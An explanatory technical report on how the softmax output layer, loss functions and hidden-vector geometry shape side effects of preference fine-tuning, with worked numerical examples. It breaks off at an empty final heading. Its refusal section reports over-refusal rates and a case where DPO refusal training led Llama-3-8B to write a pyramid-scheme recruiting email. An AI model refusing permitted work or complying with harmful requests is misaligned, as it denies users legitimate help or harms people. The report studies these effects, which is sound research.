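# Does the choice of output normalization shape the side effects of alignment fine-tuning?

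## What is output normalization, and what are the side effects in question?

A language model writes text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. Before each token, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The output normalization is the function that turns these logits into a probability distribution over the next token. Nearly every language model uses the softmax function for this.

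After a model has learned to predict text, developers fine-tune it so that its answers suit people better, often using human judgements of which of two responses is preferable. This training works, but it has side effects. Fine-tuned models tend to give less varied answers, their probabilities become a worse guide to whether an answer is right, and training meant to make them refuse dangerous requests sometimes makes them refuse fewer of them. All of this training passes through the softmax, so the softmax is an obvious possible cause. It is unclear how much it contributes, because the layer that computes the logits, the loss that training minimizes and the choice of training examples also affect the same probabilities.

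### From a hidden vector to a probability

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model as a neural network followed by an output layer and a softmax. The network converts the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden vector. The output layer is a matrix with one row per token, called the token's unembedding. A token's logit is the dot product of its unembedding and the hidden vector. The softmax then converts the logits into probabilities.

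Take a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden vector of (2, 1):

| Token | Row of the output layer | Logit | Exponential of the logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | (1, 0) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.644 |
| No | (0, 1) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.237 |
| Maybe | (0.5, −1) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.087 |
| Never | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0.37 | 0.032 |

The logit of "Maybe", for instance, is 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 0. The exponentials add up to 11.48, and dividing each by that total gives the probabilities. For logits z_1, z_2 and so on, the softmax is

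p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Logits of 12, 11, 10 and 9, for example, give the same four probabilities as before. *On Controllable Sparse Alternatives to Softmax* (2018) also lists this property for sparsemax, a normalization that can give exact zeros, but not for dividing each score by the sum, which may not give valid probabilities when scores are negative. Multiplying the logits does change the probabilities. Doubling them raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.644 to 0.865, so a model can become much more confident while its ranking of the tokens stays the same.

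The softmax never gives a token a probability of zero, because exponentials are always positive. Lowering the logit of "Never" from −1 to −20 would still leave it a probability of about two in ten billion. The support of a distribution is the set of tokens with a probability above zero, so under the softmax it is always the entire vocabulary. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) proves that, under the softmax, the difference between two tokens' logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

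Under any output normalization, raising one token's probability lowers the total probability of the others, because probabilities must add up to one. Under softmax, raising one token's logit lowers every other token's probability by the same percentage. For example, if the logit of "No" goes from 1 to 2, its probability rises to 0.458, and each of the other three tokens loses 29 percent of its probability. The percentage is the same because softmax turns each score into a positive number separately and then divides by the total. Any normalization built that way has this property, but sparsemax does not.

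Output normalization is easy to confuse with two other operations inside the model that have similar names. The attention mechanism, which weighs earlier parts of the text, has its own softmax, which distributes weight over positions in the text rather than over the vocabulary. Layer normalization rescales the hidden vector to keep its numbers within a manageable range. It is usually applied just before the output layer and produces no probabilities. The output softmax can be replaced without changing either operation.

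### What training does to the logits

For next-token prediction the loss is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. If that token was "No", the loss in the example is −log 0.237, or 1.44. As Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, write it, the gradient of this loss with respect to the logits is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the one-hot target, which has a 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. Here that comes to

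(0.644, 0.237, 0.087, 0.032) − (0, 1, 0, 0) = (0.644, −0.763, 0.087, 0.032)

Training moves the logits in the opposite direction, so the logit for "No" goes up and every other logit goes down in proportion to its current probability. The four entries sum to zero, which *The Z-loss* (2016) interprets as competition between the logits. If the logits could move freely, one step of size 1 would raise the probability of "No" from 0.237 to 0.531.

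Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies this same procedure to chosen examples. Each example pairs a prompt with a good response, and none shows what to avoid. Training lowers the summed cross-entropy over the tokens of the response.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) brings in comparisons. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lays out the standard sequence: start from a model that already follows instructions, collect human choices between responses, train a separate reward model to predict those choices, and then adjust the language model so that its own responses earn a high predicted reward. A frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, acts as an anchor. Writing π for the model in training and π_ref for the reference, RLHF maximizes

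average reward − β · KL(π, π_ref)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over responses y that the current model samples for a prompt x. It grows fast when the current model gives high probability to responses that are improbable under the reference model. β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same goal without a reward model or sampling during training. Each example consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. Let m_c be the logarithm of the chosen response's current probability divided by its probability under the reference model, and m_r the same for the rejected response. The loss is

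−log σ(β · (m_c − m_r))

where σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. At the start the two models agree, both terms are zero and the loss is 0.693. Now suppose that "No" is the chosen response and "Never" the rejected one, and that training halves the probability of "No" while cutting that of "Never" to a tenth. With β at 0.1 the loss falls to 0.616. The chosen response has become half as likely and the loss has still improved, because DPO looks only at the gap. Razin and colleagues' name for such a fall is likelihood displacement.

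Ren and Sutherland find that DPO's gradient with respect to the logits contains the difference between prediction and target twice, once for the chosen response and once, with its sign reversed, for the rejected one. SFT lacks the reversed term. The source of the responses also matters. On-policy training uses responses sampled from the current model, so they tend to have high probability under that model. Off-policy training uses responses from another source, such as a different model or a human writer, and the model being trained may initially assign them very little probability.

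### The side effects and how researchers measure them

The entropy of a prediction, −Σ p log p, measures how spread out its probability is. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token has an equal share. The four-token example has an entropy of 0.95 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms) out of a possible 1.39, and doubling the logits cuts it to 0.46. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked the entropy of the first answer token on 22,267 factual questions through the published training stages of Tülu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1 8B. It fell from 3.63 nats in the base model to 2.82 after SFT, 2.15 after DPO and 1.94 after a final round of reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The largest drop came during SFT, before training used any preference pairs.

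Measuring how concentrated a model's whole responses are requires sampling. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, drew 16 responses per prompt from versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and measured how far apart the responses were in meaning. The average distance was 0.32 for the base model and 0.11 to 0.12 for the finished models. The Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct responses the 16 contain, fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. The variety of wording held steady or grew, so the finished models were expressing the same content in different words. Some of the lost variety in meaning is welcome, because it came from mistakes that the finished models no longer make.

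The same experiment gives an early reason to doubt that the softmax causes all of the side effects. Two lines of Olmo 3 went through the same sequence of methods on different data. One lost 62 percent of the base model's diversity at SFT and 4 percent at DPO, while the other lost 38 percent at SFT and 23 percent at DPO. The comparison is imperfect because the second line started its SFT from the first line's SFT model, but both lines used the same output normalization, so it cannot explain why they differ.

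Calibration is agreement between the probability a model gives its answers and how often they are right. If it is well calibrated, about 80 percent of the answers it gives with probability 0.8 are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

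ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) · |accuracy − confidence|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, which fall into two confidence bins. In the first bin, it answers 60 questions with an average confidence of 0.95 and gets 45 right, for an accuracy of 0.75 and a gap of 0.20. In the second, it answers 40 questions with an average confidence of 0.55 and gets 24 right, for an accuracy of 0.60 and a gap of 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14. The model is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second, but the errors don't cancel because ECE uses the absolute value of each gap.

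Measured calibration error depends on how a paper bins answers and how it defines confidence. Huang and colleagues use ten bins, whereas *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses bins that hold equal numbers of answers. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) defines confidence as the highest predicted probability, which suits multiple-choice questions. For free answers, Huang and colleagues use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which also depends on phrasing. One Mistral 7B model seemed less overconfident after SFT, giving 13 wrong answers at a confidence of 0.95 or more, compared with 186 for its base model. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model answering in full sentences, whose filler words lower the mean. Its first-token distribution had in fact become more concentrated, with entropy falling by more than a third.

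*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared fine-tuning methods on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with the softmax held fixed. It found good calibration after SFT but worse calibration after DPO or reinforcement learning. Its DPO data were unusual, though, because the rejected response was an empty string for two of the tasks.

Measuring a change in refusal requires two measures, because a model can refuse harmless prompts or comply with harmful ones. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) defines the over-refusal rate as the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses, and the harmful-compliance rate as the share of toxic prompts to which it gives an unsafe answer. The two rates were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.03) across 21 open models, most of them now a few generations old. Llama-3-8B refused 11 percent of harmless prompts on one benchmark and complied harmfully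 on 0.3 percent of toxic ones; for Airavata, an Indian model, the figures were 41 and 12 percent. A refusal rate alone is therefore weak evidence of a model's safety. Other language models graded the responses, and two graders largely agreed on over-refusal but differed considerably on harmful compliance. Developers of current systems also look at both errors. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests in cybersecurity coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also over-refuses more.

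The side effect that matters most for this report is a change opposite to the one intended. When Razin and colleagues used preference optimization to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a benchmark of such requests fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. Some chatbots in 2023 drew the opposite complaint because they refused harmless requests, such as explaining how to "kill" a computer process. Lambert thinks it is inaccurate to blame the training method for those refusals, and points to the developers' data guidelines.

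### Four things that go by the name of softmax

Strictly, the softmax is only the function that maps logits to probabilities, and changing the output normalization means replacing that function. *Sigsoftmax* (2018) presents it separately, as a function applied to the output of a matrix, and defines the loss afterwards. Complaints about "the softmax" are often about adjacent components rather than the function itself.

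The loss function is a separate choice from the output normalization. With softmax and cross-entropy, the gradient is the prediction minus the target, because the logarithm in the loss undoes the exponential in the softmax. *Sigsoftmax* notes that the derivative of log-softmax also avoids the division by zero that can occur with a bare logarithm. Changing either the normalization or the loss changes the gradient. Huang and colleagues show that the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between chosen and rejected responses widens, with no finite gap that minimizes it. This follows from the sigmoid in the loss, so it would hold however the model computed its probabilities.

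The output layer, which produces the logits before normalization, can also cause side effects. Real models have a few thousand hidden dimensions for a vocabulary of perhaps a hundred thousand tokens, so the logits cannot vary independently. In the four-token example there are two dimensions, and the logit of "Never" always equals that of "No" minus that of "Yes". Suppose training keeps the matrix fixed and takes one gradient step of size 1 on the hidden vector, again with "No" as the target. The vector moves from (2, 1) to about (1.34, 1.82), and the probability of "No" rises to 0.517, much as before. But the probability of "Never" also rises, from 0.032 to 0.135, although a gradient step on the logits themselves would have lowered it slightly. The example exaggerates the effect because it has so few dimensions. But the tie between the two tokens comes from the matrix, so a different normalization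 would receive logits tied in the same way.

Finally, RLHF has an exponential of its own. Lambert derives the distribution over whole responses that best trades reward r against the KL penalty:

π_best(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula looks like a softmax, but it ranges over complete responses, and its exponential comes from the KL penalty. The formula alone can concentrate probability severely. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 1, the better one becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other at β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.1. A model with a different output normalization, trained on the same objective, would have the same target distribution.

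## Where does the probability go when a softmax model is trained away from a response?

Preference optimization makes rejected responses less likely, so something else must become more likely. In their DPO experiments, Ren and Sutherland found that the probability went to whichever tokens were already the most likely. After enough training, every response they tracked had become less likely, including the chosen response, which training was meant to favor. They named this the squeezing effect and traced it to the softmax.

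### One training step in three factors

Ren and Sutherland ask what one step of gradient descent on a training example does to the prediction on some other example. For a small step of size η, the answer is a product of three factors:

change in log-probabilities ≈ −η · A · K · G

G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits on the training example, and it sets the direction and strength of the update. In SFT, G is the prediction minus the target. In DPO, it is the chosen response's term minus the rejected response's term, with both terms multiplied by β(1 − a), where a is the sigmoid of the margin β · (m_c − m_r). At the start of training, a is 0.5. As the margin grows, a approaches 1 and both terms shrink toward zero.

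K, the empirical neural tangent kernel, measures how much the push carries over to the other example. It is the product of the logits' gradients, with respect to the model's parameters, on the two examples. It is large when both predictions depend on the same parameters in the same way. In a small handwritten-digit classifier, for example, training on a 4 also raised the probability of "4" for images of similar-looking digits such as 9, but barely affected images that looked different.

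A depends only on the current prediction. It turns changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities by subtracting their average, weighted by the current probabilities, from each one. A token whose logit rises by less than this average therefore loses probability.

The softmax determines A and, together with the loss, G. K comes from the network and its output layer, so changing the output normalization would not change the formula for K. For a response of many tokens, the same equation holds at each position, with a sum over the positions of the training response. This relies on teacher forcing, in which the model learns to predict each token from the preceding tokens of the training response rather than from its own output. It also relies on K being fairly stable, so that examples that strongly influence each other continue to do so. Ren and Sutherland checked this stability directly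 on the digit classifier. Computing K for language models takes too much computation, so they tracked a lower bound instead.

### Which tokens gain

The simplest case has a single prediction and logits that can move freely, so that K only rescales the step. Suppose training pushes down token y by lowering log p_y. The logits then change by

Δz_i = η · p_i for every other token i, and Δz_y = −η · (1 − p_y)

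Every other token's logit rises, in proportion to its current probability. The weighted average of all these changes is η · (Σ_j p_j² − p_y), and subtracting it gives the change in log-probability:

Δ log p_i ≈ η · (p_i − (Σ_j p_j² − p_y))

So a token other than y gains only if its probability exceeds Σp_j² − p_y, where the sum runs over all tokens, including y. The sum of squares measures how concentrated the distribution is. It is 1 if one token has all the probability, and close to 0 if a large vocabulary shares it evenly. The threshold is therefore high when the distribution is peaked and y is unlikely.

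A model might continue "The sky is" with "blue" (probability 0.60), "clear" (0.30), "grey" (0.09) or "loud" (0.01). The squares of these probabilities add up to 0.458. The table gives the exact result of pushing down each token in turn with a step of size 1.

| Target of the push | Threshold for the others | blue | clear | grey | loud | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.93 |
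| blue | −0.142 | 0.439 | 0.442 | 0.108 | 0.011 | 1.01 |
| clear | 0.158 | 0.809 | 0.110 | 0.073 | 0.007 | 0.64 |
| grey | 0.368 | 0.708 | 0.262 | 0.023 | 0.007 | 0.72 |
| loud | 0.448 | 0.683 | 0.253 | 0.062 | 0.002 | 0.79 |

Pushing down "loud" lowers its probability by less than 0.008 but raises that of "blue" by 0.083, about eleven times as much. Nearly all of that gain comes from "clear" and "grey", although the training example did not penalize either. Pushing down "blue" spreads the distribution out instead, because the threshold is negative and so every other token gains.

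A token whose probability is already low can cause this much movement because the loss uses the logarithm of that probability. The push on log p_y lowers the logit of "loud" by 0.99, and would lower it by about as much if the probability were one in a million. A loss that penalized the probability itself would multiply the whole gradient by p_y, making the step a hundred times smaller here. The squeezing effect therefore needs both the softmax and the logarithm to be this strong.

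### The proof, and what it leaves open

Ren and Sutherland prove two guarantees for logistic regression, where a fixed feature vector feeds a trainable output matrix and a softmax:

- The token under attack loses probability.
- The most likely of the remaining tokens gains probability.

Both hold for steps of any size. The proof compares each token's new probability with its old one. If Δz_i is the change in token i's logit, then

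new p_i / old p_i = 1 / Σ_j p_j · exp(Δz_j − Δz_i)

A token gains probability if its sum is below 1. The target, which is the token being trained against, must lose probability because its logit falls while every other logit rises, making every other exponential greater than 1. The most likely remaining token must gain. Logits rise in proportion to probability, so no other logit rises by more, and the target's logit falls. None of the exponentials therefore exceeds 1, and at least one is below 1. In the example, when "loud" is the target, the sum for "blue" is 0.878, so the probability of "blue" rises from 0.600 to 0.683.

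For tokens in between, some exponentials are above 1 and some below, and the outcome depends on the whole distribution. Here they offer three trends, without guarantees:

- Likely tokens tend to gain and unlikely ones to lose.
- A more peaked distribution squeezes harder, until only the top token gains.
- The less likely the token under attack, the more the others lose.

The threshold rule is consistent with all three. Ren and Sutherland also say that the lost probability goes largely to the top token, but this is a stronger claim than they prove. For example, if all tokens start out equally likely, every token except the one being trained away from gains the same amount. A longer feature vector acts like a larger step and strengthens all of these movements.

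They illustrated the cases with a random classifier of 50 classes. When every class had a probability of about 0.02, pushing one down spread the lost probability evenly over the rest. They then made classes 5 to 11 likely and pushed down class 11, the most likely. Its probability went to other likely classes (6, 9 and 10) and left the unlikely ones almost unchanged. When they instead pushed down class 42, which had a probability of roughly one in 100,000, class 11 gained a lot and all the other classes fell, including 6, 9 and 10. The pattern was more pronounced with 1,000 classes, perhaps because the effective step was larger.

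All of this concerns the negative half of DPO. The positive half can cancel it. At the first token of a response, the chosen and rejected responses have the same text before them, so the model makes one prediction for both. Write e_c and e_r for the one-hot targets of the chosen and rejected token. The DPO gradient is then proportional to

(p − e_c) − (p − e_r) = e_r − e_c

The prediction p cancels, which also removes the term that raised likely tokens more than unlikely ones. If "grey" is the chosen token and "loud" the rejected one, a step of size 1 gives probabilities of (0.522, 0.261, 0.213, 0.003). The probability of "grey" more than doubles and that of "blue" falls, as one would want.

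Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this cancellation, which Razin and colleagues had pointed out, but argue that squeezing still dominates where the preceding texts differ. Once the chosen and rejected responses diverge, the pushes on them act on different predictions. How much these pushes still offset each other depends on K, and Ren and Sutherland leave that interaction to future work. The interaction matters for likelihood displacement, which involves the hidden vectors as well as the softmax.

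The rule about tokens is also harder to apply to whole responses, because a long response can be very improbable and still consist mostly of predictable tokens, such as the end of a common phrase. Pushing down those tokens spreads probability out, as with "blue", and only pushing down the surprising tokens squeezes it. A rejected response contains both kinds, so we can't use the rule to predict which effect will be stronger over the whole response.

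### What happened in language models

To see which effect is stronger in practice, Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned Pythia models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models of 0.5 and 1.8 billion. They drew 5,000 training examples from each of two preference datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they also collected other responses: ChatGPT's rephrasings of the chosen and rejected responses, answers to different questions, unrelated English sentences and shuffled words. They measured the log-probability of each response after every 25 updates.

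During SFT, the chosen response became steadily more likely. The probability of rephrasings rose a little and then fell, while the probability of versions with shuffled words fell from the start. Responses to other training questions kept becoming more likely, even though they didn't answer the prompt. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is one source of hallucination, since the model becomes more likely to answer one question with material from another.

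Under DPO, by contrast, the gap between the chosen and rejected responses kept widening, as the loss requires, but the chosen response's probability rose only briefly before it fell. Rephrasings of the chosen response fell faster than the response itself, and rephrasings of the rejected response fell faster still. K would produce this ordering, because raising or lowering the probability of one response moves similar responses in the same direction. But unrelated sentences and shuffled words also fell quickly, even though lowering the rejected response should affect them only weakly.

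To find the missing probability, they took the most likely next token at each position of the chosen response, whether or not it matched the response, and added up the log-probabilities of these tokens. The total rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs of DPO (an epoch is one pass through the data). The log-probability of the chosen response itself had risen by less during SFT, from −130 to −90. The top tokens do not necessarily form a response the model would write, because each is predicted from the preceding text of the chosen response. But the individual predictions became much more peaked, as expected from squeezing. Ren and Sutherland suspect that this also explains why models sometimes repeat phrases after long DPO training.

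Two variations support the account. In the first, the models went through zero, one or ten epochs of SFT before DPO, with the same learning rate in both stages. The longer the SFT, the faster the probability of other responses fell under DPO. This fits the trend for peaked distributions, because longer SFT makes predictions more peaked and rejected responses less likely. In the second, the rejected responses were added to the SFT data so that they were no longer improbable when DPO began. This slowed the decline.

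The pattern held across the models and both datasets, but the models are small and fairly old. More importantly for this question, they all used a softmax. The results agree with a prediction derived from the softmax, but they cannot show that a model with another output normalization would have behaved differently.

### Why reinforcement learning can do the opposite

Research on reinforcement learning seems to contradict the squeezing effect. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems with checkable answers. They used GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each problem, and set the group size to 16. A response's advantage is the difference between its reward and the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes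 a response's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

They separated the two halves:

| Tokens used in training | Final entropy per token | Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage zero or positive | 0.015 | 42.3% |
| Advantage zero or negative | 0.884 | 42.7% |
| All (GRPO, four updates per batch) | 0.018 | 45.0% |

Before training, the entropy was about 0.37 and the accuracy was 20.4 percent. Penalizing sampled responses more than doubled the entropy and rewarding them reduced it to nearly zero, but the model learned about equally well either way. Jin and colleagues report that their findings also hold for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

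In the sky example, a penalty can spread probability out or concentrate it on the top token, depending on which token is penalized. In reinforcement learning, the penalized tokens come from the model itself, so they are mostly likely tokens, such as "blue", and pushing them down spreads the probability out. Off-policy DPO takes its rejected responses from elsewhere, and they contain more unlikely tokens, such as "loud". Pushing those down concentrates probability on the token the model already favors.

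Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, which assumes small steps but not freely moving logits. If a token's probability is above a baseline, penalizing the token raises entropy and rewarding it lowers entropy. The baseline is a weighted geometric mean of the other tokens' probabilities. Each token's weight is its share of the probability that the penalized token gives up, and the weight is negative if that token also loses probability. For "blue" the baseline is about 0.25, and its probability of 0.60 is safely above that, so penalizing "blue" raises entropy. For "loud" the baseline is above 1, which no probability can exceed, so penalizing "loud" lowers entropy. Squeezing is therefore consistent with the theorem, because it is a case where the theorem's condition fails.

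Li and colleagues checked the condition while training Qwen3-4B-Base with three methods: one that only rewards, one that only penalizes, and GRPO, which does both. In all three, the sampled responses were likely enough on average to meet the condition, and those with a positive advantage were consistently more likely than those with a negative one. Li and colleagues think this difference is why entropy falls under GRPO even though its advantages average zero.

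Squeezing can also occur within reinforcement learning. GRPO clips its updates, so it stops pushing a token down once its probability has fallen by a set fraction since sampling. Unlikely tokens reach that limit first. In the sky example, the same step removes 77 percent of the probability of "loud" and only 27 percent of that of "blue". When Jin and colleagues varied the limit, the final entropy was 0.047 at 12 percent, 0.018 at the default of 20 percent, and 0.016 at 28 percent. Squeezing predicts that entropy will fall as the limit rises, although the drop from 20 to 28 percent is tiny.

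The explanation in terms of likely and unlikely tokens is still incomplete. Suppose training penalizes every token the model samples by the same amount. Each penalty changes the logit of "blue" by −0.40 if "blue" was sampled and by +0.60 if another token was. Since "blue" is sampled 60 percent of the time, these changes average out to zero, as they do for every other token. The effect on entropy must therefore depend on which samples are penalized. Jin and colleagues cite earlier analyses by Liu and by Cui and colleagues, who similarly concluded that entropy collapses mainly through tokens that are both likely and have a high advantage.

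The same arithmetic makes the contrast between rewards and penalties harder to explain. If "clear" is the only right answer, rewarding it whenever the model samples it changes the four logits, on average, by −0.18, +0.21, −0.027 and −0.003. Penalizing the other three answers whenever the model samples them changes the logits by exactly the same average amounts. Rewards and penalties are therefore equivalent in this idealized setting, yet the final entropies of 0.015 and 0.884 are far apart.

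The difference must come from something the idealization leaves out, such as the limited number of samples, the weight given to each problem, the sharing of parameters between predictions, or repeated updates on the same samples. There is some evidence that repeated updates matter. Ordinary GRPO ended at an entropy of 0.118 with one update per batch, 0.023 with two, and 0.018 with four, though more updates also mean more training. According to Ren and Sutherland, Choshen and colleagues (2020) introduced penalties for a translation model by shifting its rewards from a range of 0 to 1 to a range of −0.5 to 0.5, and the model's predictions became more peaked. So penalizing a model's own samples does not always raise entropy, and the single-token rule only partly explains the conflict with DPO.

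Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, proves that for a softmax model with free logits, the gradient of the average reward is never larger than twice the entropy. On-policy learning therefore halts as the entropy approaches zero, because the model hardly ever samples anything new to learn from. Off-policy DPO has no such limit. The dataset keeps supplying improbable responses, and the push on an improbable token stays near full strength however peaked the prediction is. The factor β(1 − a) does weaken the push, but it depends on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, not on entropy.

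### Does gradient descent favour low entropy anyway?

*Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (Varre, Rofin and Flammarion, 2026) suggests that models with a softmax drift toward low entropy even when training penalizes no response. The paper analyses gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, in a model that turns a list of trainable scores into weights with a softmax and uses the weights to average the columns of a trainable matrix.

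The weights and the columns reinforce each other. A column with a larger weight receives larger updates, which make it more useful for reducing the loss. If it is more useful than the weighted average, its score rises, and so does its weight. Under a logistic loss, which always rewards a larger margin, Varre and colleagues prove that all the weight ends up on one column, even though spreading it out could achieve the same loss. This happens slowly, because the cumulative push toward one column grows only with the logarithm of training time. Under a squared loss, the error shrinks so fast that the process stops early, leaving the weights only partly concentrated.

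Varre and colleagues attribute this effect to training the scores and the matrix together, not to the softmax alone. The effect does not require an exponential, since squaring the scores and dividing by their sum could also put all the weight on one column. Dividing the raw scores by their sum typically did not do this, and sigmoids without normalization did not show the effect.

The proof uses a simplified attention head, and the tests on transformers all concern attention. Varre and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to copy a pattern from earlier in the text, and small transformers to classify sequences. They also compared two existing 7-billion-parameter language models, one with softmax attention and one with sigmoid attention, matched in hyperparameters and computing power. On 1,000 text samples, the softmax model concentrated its attention much more heavily on single tokens,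 which is good evidence about attention in models of a realistic size.

They did not test an output layer, and the proof does not apply to one. The result comes from feedback between the softmax in attention and the trainable matrix that follows it. In an output layer, the trainable matrix comes before the softmax, and the probabilities go straight into the loss. They also tried a loss that compares the model's output with a target distribution, which is closer to next-token prediction, and found a weaker tendency toward low entropy, but that model also had a trainable matrix after the softmax.

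## Why can training a model to refuse make it refuse less?

Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two chat models solely to refuse unsafe requests, and both refused fewer of them afterward. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma-2B-IT, a smaller model from Google. Refusal rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts.

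The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a collection of 450 unsafe requests, about 370 of which were used for training. The model being trained wrote two responses to each prompt, and a judge model labelled each one as a refusal or a non-refusal. A refusal was preferred over a non-refusal, and if both responses had the same label, a reward model picked the winner. Because the two models already refused most requests, more than 70 percent of the pairs were two refusals. Most of the DPO training therefore lowered the probability of one refusal relative to another.

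One prompt, for example, was a request for an email recruiting people to a pyramid scheme. Llama's chosen response began "I cannot write an email" and its rejected response began "I can't help you". After training, the model wrote the email. The reward model's ranking of refusals does not explain this, since breaking ties at random gave similar results. Refusal rates also fell under IPO, a related loss that is lowest at a fixed gap between the two responses.

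Likelihood displacement was severe. The log-probability of the chosen responses fell by an average of 48 for Llama and 59 for Gemma. Razin and colleagues used the highest learning rate that still reduced the loss, so a lower rate might have done less damage. They don't claim that DPO usually fails this way, and they point to many models it has improved.

### One prompt and one token

To find the cause, Razin and colleagues used a very simple setup. They took statements from a personality dataset, asked the model whether it would say them, and had it answer with a single token. After a short round of SFT, they ran 100 steps of DPO on one prompt with one chosen and one rejected token. They repeated this with up to ten prompts for each pair of tokens, excluding runs in which the loss ever rose.

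| Model | Chosen over rejected | Largest fall in the chosen token's probability | Gaining tokens with the same meaning | Gaining tokens with another meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Yes, yes (after a space) | |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | No (after a space) | Yes, yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Yes, yes (after a space) | |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | no, No (after a space) | yes, Yeah |
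| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | yes, Yes (after a space) | |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | sure, Sure (after a space) | Maybe, No, Never |

Much of the lost probability went to another spelling of the same answer, because a vocabulary usually has separate tokens for "Yes", "yes" and "Yes" with a space in front. Razin and colleagues call this kind of displacement benign. They call it catastrophic when the probability goes to much worse responses, such as "Yes" when training favors "No" over "Never".

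The catastrophic cases were less lasting than the table suggests, because it reports the largest fall between any two training steps. The swing to the opposite answer was brief in OLMo-1B and rare in Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. In OLMo-1B, "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average after five steps, in all eight stable runs. By step 25 it was no longer among the three tokens that had gained most, and "no" with a leading space had gained 0.90. In Gemma-2B, "yes" was among the top three gainers in only two of ten runs, and "Yeah" in one. In Llama-3-8B, "Maybe", "No" and "Never" were each among the top three in one run out of five.

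Earlier work attributed the drop in the chosen response's probability to limited model capacity, large datasets, long responses or the SFT stage, but the experiment shows that none of these is necessary. The chosen token lost probability in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on one prompt with one-token answers, and also in models that skipped SFT. SFT may still affect the size of the drop, since *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) cites an earlier analysis in which DPO depended strongly on its supervised starting point.

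### Is the softmax to blame?

The squeezing effect seems to offer an explanation: pushing down "Never" should move probability to whatever the model already favors. But in the single-token experiments the chosen and rejected tokens follow the same text, so the prediction cancels out of the DPO gradient, as it does at the first token of any response. If the logits can move freely, a step of size s raises the chosen logit by s, lowers the rejected one by s and leaves all others alone. Writing p_c and p_r for the probabilities of the chosen and rejected tokens,

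new p_c / old p_c = exp(s) / (1 + p_c · (exp(s) − 1) − p_r · (1 − exp(−s)))

The denominator can't exceed exp(s), because p_c is at most 1 and the last term only reduces the denominator. The chosen token therefore never loses probability, however large the step. The probabilities of the remaining tokens all change by the same percentage, so "Yes" cannot gain at the expense of "Maybe".

Razin and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a model with a fixed hidden vector h and a trainable output layer. The log-probability of the chosen token then grows at a rate proportional to

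(1 − p_c + p_r) · |h|²

which is never negative. This is the same kind of model in which Ren and Sutherland proved the squeezing effect, except that they pushed down a token without raising another. Razin and colleagues conclude that squeezing does not fully explain displacement, and that an explanation must include the movement of the hidden vector.

The softmax allows this cancellation because the logarithm of the ratio between two softmax probabilities depends only on their two logits. Other normalizations that turn each logit into a positive number separately and then divide by the total have the same property. Under sparsemax, the ratio generally also depends on the other tokens in the support, so a DPO step would generally push on their logits too.

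### How the hidden vector moves probability to the wrong token

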